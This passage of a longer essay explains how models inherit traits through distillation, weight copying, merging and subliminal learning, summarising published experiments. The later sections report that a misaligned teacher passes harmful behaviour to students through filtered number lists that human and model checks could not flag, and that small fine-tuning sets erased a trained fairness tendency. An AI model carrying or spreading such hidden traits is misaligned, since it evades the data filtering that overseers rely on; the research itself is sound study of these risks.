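Convergence can be useful. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), an essay on multilingual language models, points out that people also rely on such biases when they learn a language from limited and noisy examples, which helps make languages regular enough to learn. The apprentice who correctly guesses what the recipe left out relies on them too.

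## What distillation transfers through a teacher's outputs

A student model has to infer whatever its teacher's outputs leave out, just as the apprentice has to infer what the recipe leaves out. How much it has to infer depends on which outputs the developer records. For example, a model that identifies vegetables outputs "leek" when given a photograph of a leek. It computes that label from a score for every vegetable it can identify, and the scores contain much more information than the label.

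### Softened probabilities

These scores are called logits. The model turns them into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, where *z*ᵢ is the logit for answer *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The temperature is normally 1. If the logits are 5 for leek, 3 for spring onion and 0 for carrot, the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. At temperature 4, the model first divides the logits by 4, which brings the probabilities closer together.

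| | Leek | Spring onion | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Probability at temperature 4 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The softened probabilities show which wrong answers the teacher rates as more likely. A leek, for example, is much easier to mistake for a spring onion than for a carrot. The same information is present at temperature 1, but the probabilities can be too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. For another 2 it may be the other way round. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s.

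The student trains to minimise a loss that compares its own probabilities, *q*, with the teacher's, *p*, both at the same raised temperature:

Loss = −*T*² Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log *q*ⱼ

Suppose a student's logits for the leek are 5 for leek, 0 for spring onion and 3 for carrot. If you check it only against the correct answer, it is as good as the teacher, because both give "leek" a probability of 0.88. But at temperature 4 the sum in the formula (with its minus sign) comes to 1.11 for this student, compared with 0.99 for one that matches the teacher exactly. Training will therefore raise its score for spring onion and lower its score for carrot. (The minimum isn't zero because the teacher itself spreads its probability over three answers.)

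The factor *T*² is included because raising the temperature shrinks the corrections to the student's weights by roughly that factor. Hinton and colleagues recommend adding a second loss that trains the student on the correct answers. Without the *T*² factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two losses. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

### Four things a student can train on

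Many companies let customers see only the finished text, so a developer can't train a student to match the teacher's full probabilities. The developer can instead have the teacher write many answers and fine-tune the student to predict them piece by piece. Each piece is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. A thousand draws from the vegetable model would contain about 876 leeks, 118 spring onions and 6 carrots, which is enough to estimate the probabilities fairly well. But long texts rarely repeat the same context, so the training data usually contains only one draw for each, and the student has to infer the other probabilities from similar contexts.

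Another method starts from the student's own attempts. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This helps the student learn to recover from mistakes that the teacher doesn't make, which it wouldn't see if it trained only on the teacher's text. Similarly, an apprentice can't learn to rescue a curdled sauce by watching a cook whose sauces never curdle.

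All these methods use the teacher's outputs. FitNets, a method that Adriana Romero and colleagues published in 2015, uses its activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. As Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, describe it, the loss is

½ ‖*f*ₜ − *r*(*f*ₛ)‖²

where *f*ₜ and *f*ₛ are the activations of one layer in the teacher and one in the student, and *r* is a conversion that the student learns alongside everything else, because the layers may differ in size. Of the four methods, only this one trains the student's internal structure directly. It also needs access to the inside of the teacher, so its channel is no longer outputs.

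### A digit the student had never seen

Hinton and colleagues' first test used images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also trained to match the large one's probabilities at temperature 20, it made 74. It picked up some of what the large network had learned from digits shifted by up to two pixels, although it had not trained on shifted digits itself.

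They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set (87%), which is remarkable for a digit it had never seen. Most of its errors on threes came from a single number, its bias towards answering "3", which was much too low because the right answer had never been 3 during distillation. After the researchers raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the size of that correction using the test images, so the 98.6% is slightly inflated.

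The student could recognize 3s without being trained on any because the teacher's probabilities for an 8 or a 2 contain information about 3s. In a more extreme version, the student was trained only on 7s and 8s. After a similar correction, it correctly classified about 87% of images across all ten digits.

Ojha and colleagues use a very simple kind of model to explain why outputs can reveal so much. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the teacher computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 1 from two inputs, *a* and *b*. A student that learns only its answers for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets "yes", "yes" and "no", which many different rules would also produce. A student that learns the totals gets 1, 3 and −2. The first total is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −3. The student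 now has the teacher's exact weights without having seen them, and will agree with it on every input.

A finite set of outputs can be enough to reconstruct a model completely. Deep networks are much harder to reconstruct this way, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs and the student may not have the same number of layers as the teacher. In practice, students often don't match the teacher's outputs very well either.

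### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished a student's accuracy from its agreement with its teacher, meaning how often the two give the same top answer. With small networks and handwritten digits, agreement on new images rose above 99%. They then used a 56-layer network to sort photographs into 100 categories. The student had the same design as the teacher, so it could in principle have matched it perfectly, but agreement stayed below 80% even with the most training data. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, the best students agreed with it about 86% of the time.

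Even these figures overstate what the student got from its own teacher, because accurate models agree on most photographs simply by being correct. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students to imitate a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

The researchers suspected at first that the students hadn't seen enough examples. But with a smaller network, the student didn't even match its teacher on the images it trained on. It agreed with the teacher on 79% of them after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Training kept settling on weights that matched the teacher poorly, although the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution.

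To see how close a student had to start, they gave it a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With up to a quarter of the teacher's weights in the mixture, it still ended up disagreeing a lot. At 37.5% the agreement suddenly jumped to nearly 100%. Starting the student from the weights the teacher had *before* its own training made no difference to agreement, which was 77.1% compared with 77.2% from a random start. (A shared start matters far more in subliminal learning, where the training data have nothing to do with the trait.)

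Matching the teacher less closely isn't always bad. Some student models in Stanton and colleagues' experiments were more accurate than their teachers, which would have been impossible if they had matched them perfectly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement always fell short of 100%, but that students with little data gained more from distillation when they agreed more with their teacher. The connection looks weaker in language models, where *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports no significant correlation between agreement and performance overall, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

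This evidence counts against the idea that distillation copies the teacher. But agreement on ordinary test images is a crude measure of inheritance, because accurate models agree on those anyway. Behavior that the teacher doesn't share with other good models is more informative.

### Colour, trick images and other incidental properties

Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher image classifier on photographs whose brightness, contrast and colours they had randomly altered, so that it learned to ignore such changes. Its students trained only on unaltered photographs. The researchers then showed each model a photograph and a recoloured version and counted how often it classified both the same way.

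The teacher did so 92.5% of the time and a student trained without a teacher 71.3%. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities reached 82.1%, about halfway between the two. To test whether distillation would have this effect with any teacher, the researchers repeated the experiment with one that hadn't trained on altered colours, and the students' scores dropped considerably. The student in the first experiment had apparently inherited a way of handling recoloured photographs from its teacher, even though it had seen the teacher's outputs only for normal ones.

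Weaknesses carry over too, though less strongly. An adversarial image is one altered very slightly, using knowledge of a particular model's weights, to make that model misclassify it. Images that fooled the teacher also fooled a student trained without a teacher 44% of the time, and students distilled from that teacher 48–52% of the time. This small gap disappeared in a separate test with images designed to fool an unrelated network, so the distilled students weren't simply easier to fool.

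How much carried over depended on the design of the two models. Little carried over when the teacher was a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the student was a convolutional network, an older design for images. Training on the teacher's activations didn't reliably supply the missing properties either. Students that matched a middle layer gained little of the teacher's tolerance for changes in colour, though matching layers nearer the output worked better. Ojha and colleagues suggest that a student can imitate a middle layer and then process the result differently.

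Distillation can also pass on a teacher's racial bias. In one experiment, the teacher judged people's gender from photographs of their faces and was less accurate for one racial group. The student would have been roughly fair if trained only on its own photographs. Distillation made it more accurate overall, but the gain was smaller for that group, which made the student unfair.

Language models can also pick up planted errors from a teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a teacher that was trained on text with every "the" changed to "tha" and passed the misspelling on to its student. Anybody reading the teacher's text would have spotted this error. The tolerance for recoloured photographs is more interesting because the student's training data contained no recoloured photographs.

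### Comparing the insides

Two models can respond alike to recoloured photographs and still compute their answers differently. To check for such differences, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that work together on a particular task. In language models, circuits often include attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its student, DistilGPT-2, has six layers.

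Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how a teacher model and its distilled student continue a sequence of numbers such as 1, 2, 3, 4. Both have an attention head that detects numbers, one that moves them to the end of the text, and one that attends to the last number to help predict the next, but the student depends much more on each one. When the researchers disabled the number-detecting head, the margin by which the model favoured the right answer fell by 33% in the teacher and 88% in the student. The teacher has other components that can partly take over. The student had also merged the work of two of the teacher's layers into one, and lacked a component that had pushed the teacher towards the wrong answer. Haskins and Adams found similar reorganisation in two other pairs of models.

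The student almost certainly got the three heads from copied weights, not from the teacher's outputs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) explain in *What Survives Distillation?* that DistilGPT-2 began its training with copies of every other layer of GPT-2. The three pairs of heads that Haskins and Adams matched have the same numbers in both models (4, 11 and 1), though in different layers. Training on outputs would not favor putting a function in the head with the same number, and with 12 heads per layer, all three would match by chance only about once in 1,728 tries.

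This affects how to read one of Faumi and Sumanathilaka's results. They gave both models sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the continuation should be greater than 32. The student did 88% as well as the teacher, using a head in layer 4 that closely resembles one in the teacher's layer 9. They describe this as the student moving the mechanism to an earlier layer. But these are the same two heads as before, both number 1, so the student probably started with the mechanism and kept it.

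Their more telling result involves sentences that stop just before a name. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a shop and John is giving someone some milk, so the missing name should be "Mary". GPT-2 completes 94.8% of such sentences correctly, using a circuit of about two dozen heads that work in several stages. DistilGPT-2 gets 35.2%, which is worse than choosing between the names at random, and none of its heads picks out the right name as some of the teacher's do. Removing half the layers presumably broke the circuit, and training on the teacher's outputs didn't rebuild it. The student still wrote fluent text, so a developer looking only at its average performance would have seen a somewhat weaker model and missed the loss of this ability.

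Haskins and Adams tried to measure how similar two models are internally with a single score. They match each component of the teacher with the most similar one in the student, and the score is higher when the paired components matter about equally for the task. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.95 out of 1 on number sequences. Another pair was closer in performance but scored only 0.89, so similar performance doesn't guarantee a high score. A high score also doesn't show that the student can do the task. On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 still scored 0.92, although the reported figures imply that the student prefers the wrong name on average. Two models that were never teacher and student scored 0.77 on the number task, so the useful part of the scale is fairly narrow.

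*Circuit Distillation* (2025) trained students to match particular circuits in the teacher as well as its outputs. These students did better than those trained on outputs alone, and their mechanisms were more like the teacher's. This suggests that ordinary distillation doesn't transfer all of the teacher's method, at least when the student is much smaller.

### Reasoning traces

In the cases so far, the student had to infer the teacher's method from its answers. Training on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before answering, can give the student something much closer to the method itself, although a trace may leave out some of what produced the answer.

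In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how a teacher acquired such a method. The company took a base model and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each a reward for being correct and for using the right format, with no guidance on how to reason. It then calculated each answer's advantage:

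Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and we ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then made whatever led to the correct answers more likely.

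The model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work, backtrack and try other approaches. This training included no demonstrations of these habits. DeepSeek used the model to develop DeepSeek-R1, then distilled R1's reasoning into several smaller models.

DeepSeek reports that small models did better with the large model's reasoning patterns than with patterns they discovered through their own reinforcement learning. The formula may partly explain this, because if a small model gets all 16 answers to a question wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A trace from a stronger model shows it a route to an answer that it might never have found on its own.

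A better score doesn't show what the small model learned from the traces, though. To investigate this, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ in different ways. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each version. Each score is an average over four mathematics tests.

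| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original student) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps in random order | 56.1% |
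| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning matters little compared with its structure. A student trained on traces full of false statements like "1 + 1 = 3" still got much better at mathematics, but training on correct steps in the wrong order did not help. Content does matter to some extent, since a student that saw only random digits could hardly do mathematics at all. Still, if the students had mainly been memorising facts or calculations, wrong answers and false sums should have hurt them far more.

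The students trained on shuffled traces learned their teacher's phrasing but reasoned no better than before. More than 92% of their answers began with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The students trained on intact traces learned when to reconsider, as well as the words for doing it.

It's less clear how much of this method came from the teacher. The original student had already trained on an enormous amount of human text, including mathematics. It improved after training on only a few thousand traces, and also when training changed less than 5% of its weights. The trained student did about as well as the original would have with 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and someone to pick out the correct ones. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, rarely solved hard problems even in eight attempts, and gained little from the traces. The teacher may therefore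 have shown the students how to use abilities they mostly already had, instead of giving them new ones.

The students also learned only some of the teacher's behaviour. QwQ is bad at following detailed instructions, scoring 42.5% on a test where the original student scored 78.7%. After training on QwQ's mathematics and programming traces, the students still scored between 70% and 76%. The traces exposed one part of how the teacher works, and the students learned mostly that part, as you would expect from Gabora's example of the tyre.

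Later work gives some reason to be cautious about calling even that part a copy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* compared the reasoning of students and teachers as well as their answers. The match in reasoning varied with model size and distillation method, and students could improve while matching their teachers rather poorly. Nobody seems to have settled whether students trained on traces make their own teacher's characteristic mistakes on new problems.

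In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that one US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

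### Acquired by the teacher, rebuilt by the student

Distillation passes on some of what the teacher acquired in its own training. The colour-tolerant classifier became tolerant by training on altered photographs, and DeepSeek's model learned to check its work over thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning. Their students received part of the benefit without going through either process, which is Lamarckian inheritance in the broad sense. Tolerance for recoloured photographs also partly meets Hull's stricter condition, because the student's training data never required that disposition, although the student acquired only about half of it.

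The student still learns from the teacher's outputs and has to build its own mechanisms for producing them. Those mechanisms sometimes resemble the teacher's, and the very simple model with two inputs shows that they can even be identical. In larger networks, the student may merge components, do without them, or fail to rebuild a mechanism at all. The most detailed comparisons so far involve a student that began with some of its teacher's weights, so we can't tell from them how much internal structure a student would recover from outputs alone.

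Learning from a teacher's outputs is closer to how Gabora thinks children acquire a worldview than to the splitting of a droplet. The teacher's internals are therefore an uncertain guide to the student's. A detailed map of how GPT-2 predicts that the milk goes to Mary would not explain why DistilGPT-2 predicts that it goes to John.

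## Copying and merging weights: direct inheritance of internal structure

DistilGPT-2 started with copies of half of GPT-2's layers. A fine-tuned model starts with copies of all its parent's layers, so it doesn't need to rebuild any mechanisms from the parent's outputs. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), the copy includes the base model's knowledge, its way of dividing up text, its associations and cultural defaults, and things nobody can see, such as memorised training data. A copy of the older cook would have the habit with late fish too, even if nobody had ever noticed it. It's less clear how much of what a model inherits survives further training.

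### Adding and subtracting what a model has learned

A fine-tuned model and its base have the same weights in the same places, so you can subtract one from the other. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the difference a task vector:

*τ* = *θ*(fine-tuned) − *θ*(base)

Here *θ* is the list of all the model's weights. You can then add the task vector to another model with the same design:

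*θ*(new) = *θ* + *λτ*

The number *λ* controls how much of the vector to add, and developers choose it by testing different values.

Suppose a base model has only two weights. One developer fine-tunes a copy to classify satellite photographs, and another fine-tunes a copy to read digits.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Satellite model | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Satellite task vector | 0.7 | 0.1 |
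| Digit model | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Digit task vector | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Base plus both vectors, *λ* = 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Base plus both vectors, *λ* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The last row is also the plain average of the two fine-tuned models. The satellite task mostly changes the first weight and the digit task mostly changes the second, so adding both vectors keeps most of each change. The two vectors are at right angles. Ilharco and colleagues found that real task vectors are usually nearly at right angles to each other too, and speculate that this is why they can be added with little interference.

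With image classifiers, adding two task vectors produced a single model that kept an average of 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. The best model combining all eight tasks kept 91.2%.

Task vectors can also be subtracted. To make GPT-2 less toxic, the researchers fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced the share only to 1.8%.

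### Why merging usually needs a common base

All of these experiments used models with the same base. Averaging two independently trained networks usually fails badly, even if both are good at the same task.

Suppose a small network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two internal units. The first unit copies *a*, the second copies *b*, and the output is twice the first unit minus twice the second, or 2*a* − 2*b*. Another network has the same units in the opposite order, so its output is twice the second unit minus twice the first, which is also 2*a* − 2*b*. If you average their weights, each unit computes half of *a* plus half of *b*, and both output weights become zero. The merged network therefore outputs 0 for every input, even though the two original networks compute the same function.

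By the formula in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), the units in a network with two internal layers of ten units each can be ordered in (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways that compute exactly the same thing. Independent training produces an essentially arbitrary one of these orderings, while fine-tuned copies of one base model tend to keep each unit in its existing role.

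They also stay close together, which limits the damage that averaging can do. For two trained models with weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, Song and Zheng give the bound

loss of the averaged model − average loss of the two models ≤ (*L*/8) ‖*θ*₁ − *θ*₂‖²

where *L* limits how sharply the loss can curve. If the models are twice as far apart, the worst case is four times as bad.

A common base does for task vectors roughly what a common genetic code did for genes in Vetsigian and colleagues' account. A change that is useful in one model is useful in another with the same base because the weights around it play the same roles. A common base fits the original meaning of an innovation-sharing protocol very well, but it is a much stricter requirement than a shared language, which lets models with completely different designs learn from each other's text.

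Some networks can be merged without a common base. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reorder the units of one network so that its calculations interfere as little as possible with the other's, and then add the weights. They merged a small network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothes. The merged network's predictions were roughly those you'd get by running both networks and adding their logits. These networks are tiny compared with language models, which still normally need a common base to be merged.

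### Family trees of models

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep, for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They measured resemblance by comparing the labels on each model's page, such as its licence, languages and task, which they treated as the model's DNA. Models from the same family had more similar labels than random pairs did.

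But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random errors in inheritance would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings would differ by both sets of errors. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. A child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of cases and its task in 23%. Licences shifted from restrictive towards permissive, lists of supported languages shrank towards English alone, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's.

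This is better evidence about developers than about what models inherit. A model's weights don't determine its licence. About 30% of derivative models have documentation containing a phrase like "automatically generated", so some siblings probably look alike because their developers used the same software, just as the dry stone wallers build alike because they work with the same stones.

A model's weights are better evidence of its ancestry than its documentation, because developers don't have to name the parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of the models on the site have no parent listed. The paper's tool compares samples of weights from the same positions in two models. On a scale where 1 means that the samples point in the same direction, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model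 of the same shape. In a test, the tool found the right parent for all 13 descendants. For one merged model, it also estimated the proportions in which the parents were combined to within 0.011 of the published values.

The method in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) still detected a model's ancestry from such traces after further training on 500 billion tokens. Distillation leaves no comparable trace in the weights, so these methods can't identify a student's teacher.

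### What survives further training

A model's weights can be recognisable as its parent's even when it behaves quite differently. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned each of two base models on each of two datasets to separate the influence of the base model from that of later training. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it.

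Models built on the same base model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting the models by base scored 0.104 and sorting them by data scored 0.028, so both groupings were loose. Two other base models showed the same pattern.

The results are more mixed for tendencies that researchers plant deliberately. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a language model from scratch. For one version, they added documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the data. All the versions then had identical further training, including on safety. When tested with an instruction that encouraged good behaviour, the version trained on the added documents chose the misaligned option in 9% of scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary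 version. Another version, trained on extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, at first chose misaligned options more often than the ordinary version. After the further training it chose them less often, so the bad tendency didn't survive in this experiment.

A small amount of fine-tuning data can also remove most of a good tendency while leaving the related knowledge intact. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose ships' crews according to a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples replaced by ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter,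 the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions knew the charter and endorsed it about equally.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for a whole language in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained a model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before the hundredth training step, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only later. If the researchers put French back into the training data before this deterioration, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning was much harder afterwards. In a model trained on an artificial grammar, the gap between the two kinds of forgetting was orders of magnitude longer.

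Luo and colleagues explain the gap by two kinds of movement in the weights. Every training step pushes the model away from the unwanted behaviour, so after *t* steps at learning rate *η* (the size of each correction) the weights have moved roughly *ηt* in that direction. The representations deteriorate because random differences between batches of examples shift the weights, with no consistent push against the representations. These random movements partly cancel, so the distance grows only as *η*√*t*. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/*η* for the behaviour and 1/*η*² for the representations. If you halve the learning rate, the behaviour should take twice as long to disappear and the representations four times as long. Experiments at three learning rates fitted this prediction.

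Fine-tuning removes other traits unintentionally. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models match human behaviour better than the fine-tuned models made from them. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model got 24 of the 43 biological identifiers it had known beforehand wrong at some point during fine-tuning. It was much less likely to get identifiers wrong if they were also in the fine-tuning data.

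How a model acquires a trait may affect how long the trait lasts. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model that learned beneficial traits through reinforcement learning. Harmful fine-tuning lowered its score on a misalignment test by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a version without this reinforcement learning.

### Cloning, sex and gene transfer

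Copying weights passes on acquired changes about as directly as possible, since the copy starts with the trained weights, like the Lamarckian child that starts at 0.9. This still counts as Lamarckian, though a strict reader of Hull might object that training changes a model's weights and behaviour together, so no acquired behaviour has to be turned back into hereditary instructions. That step matters in animals because what they acquire and what they pass on are made of different things, whereas a model acquires and passes on the same thing, its weights.

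This directness also makes copying unlike culture in Gabora's theory, where children have to build their own worldviews from fragments of other people's. A copied model gets one parent's whole structure at once and builds nothing. This cloning fits Gabora's model of a primitive replicator, Kauffman's dividing droplet, better than a child's upbringing does.

Laufer and colleagues compare fine-tuning to asexual reproduction and merging to sexual reproduction. The second comparison is looser because a child gets each copy of a gene whole from one parent, whereas averaging can give a merged model a weight of 0.5 when its parents had 0.9 and 0.1. Adding one task vector is more like a cell taking in a useful gene from a relative. Gabora based communal exchange on this kind of gene transfer, so merging fits the biological origin of her idea quite well, but it fits the cultural version less well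 because the receiving model doesn't interpret the task vector. A developer adds the vector, which includes everything that fine-tuning changed, even changes the developer didn't want or know about.

The best argument against calling this cloning is that fine-tuning reworks what a model inherited, as people rework their upbringing. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines an internal pattern linked to giving in to cues, such as an answer that the user suggests. The pattern was faint in base models. Later training made it three to five times stronger and reoriented it so that it affected behaviour coherently. The ship dispatchers, too, inherited the same training on the charter and used it very differently. Gabora thinks that worldviews keep reorganising themselves throughout life, and fine-tuning also reorganises what a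 model inherited.

Further training does rework a model's structure, but only after the model has inherited it. A copied model is complete without further training, whereas a child nobody had raised would have very little worldview to rework. Fine-tuning also often leaves most of the structure alone. Studies summarised in *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) find that it tends to add a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities or improve existing circuits, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) cites a finding that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's weights. The objection becomes stronger the longer training goes on, because the slow drift that Luo and colleagues measured can eventually wear away even structures that nobody was trying to remove. The child model may then keep little from its parent except a recognisable pattern in its weights.

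## Subliminal learning: traits passed through unrelated data

In distillation, unlike in copying weights, developers can read the teacher's outputs first and discard whatever they don't want the student to learn. This filtering may give them less control than it appears to, because Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has no meaningful connection to that trait.

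### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher and the student started as copies of the same model. The researchers used a system prompt, an instruction that a model receives before the user's question, to tell the teacher to love owls. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and filtered out any answer that wasn't a plain list in the required format. Then they fine-tuned the student, which had no such prompt, on the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal.

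With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite gave those answers 12% of the time. This control matters because training on lists of numbers might change how a model talks about animals regardless of the teacher's favourite.

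The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. A more worrying trait could be passed on too. One teacher became misaligned after training on insecure code, meaning here that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Students trained on its lists of numbers also became misaligned, even when the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened to students trained on its maths solutions, although the researchers kept only correct ones that seemed free of misalignment. Students of well-behaved teachers didn't become misaligned.

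To check whether some trace of the owls had got past the filter, Cloud and colleagues read many of the lists themselves, asked other models to identify the trait, and put examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait. They also found that shuffling the numbers within each list destroys the signal, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so the signal can't simply be that an owl-loving model uses certain numbers more often.

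The best evidence against leftover meaning in the number lists comes from students with a different base model. A teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its favourite animal through the lists to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the lists had carried some meaning related to owls, the Qwen student should have been able to learn the preference too.

The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved weights. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, accordingly loosens the condition from the same base model to the "same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

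### Recognising digits after training on noise

Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s without training on any images of them, but its training data included the probability the teacher gave to each image being a 3. Cloud and colleagues removed that information too. They gave a digit classifier a few spare outputs besides the ten for digits. The teacher was trained on labelled digits using only those ten, but its spare outputs also changed because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started with the teacher's initial weights and learned to match only the spare outputs, on images of random noise.

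Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times with three spare outputs. On average, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The result depends on the starting weights. In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a student that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5%. Training the hidden layers is also essential. When the researchers froze these layers and trained only the connections to the spare outputs, accuracy stayed at 8%.

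### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights *θ*, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the table of how much each output on an input *x* changes per small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs on *x* then differ from the student's by about *Jd*.

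The student trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the student's weights by

*s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*

where *η* is the learning rate. To compare the two changes, take their inner product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. It is positive if the changes point in broadly the same direction:

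*d* · *s* = *η* *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = *η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. The input *x* affects the result only through *J*, which is why it can be noise or a list of numbers.

This also affects the student's behaviour. If the teacher got *d* from a small gradient descent step on some task, then *d* points in the direction that reduces the error on that task fastest. A small step by the student with *d* · *s* > 0 therefore also reduces that error, even though the student has never seen the task.

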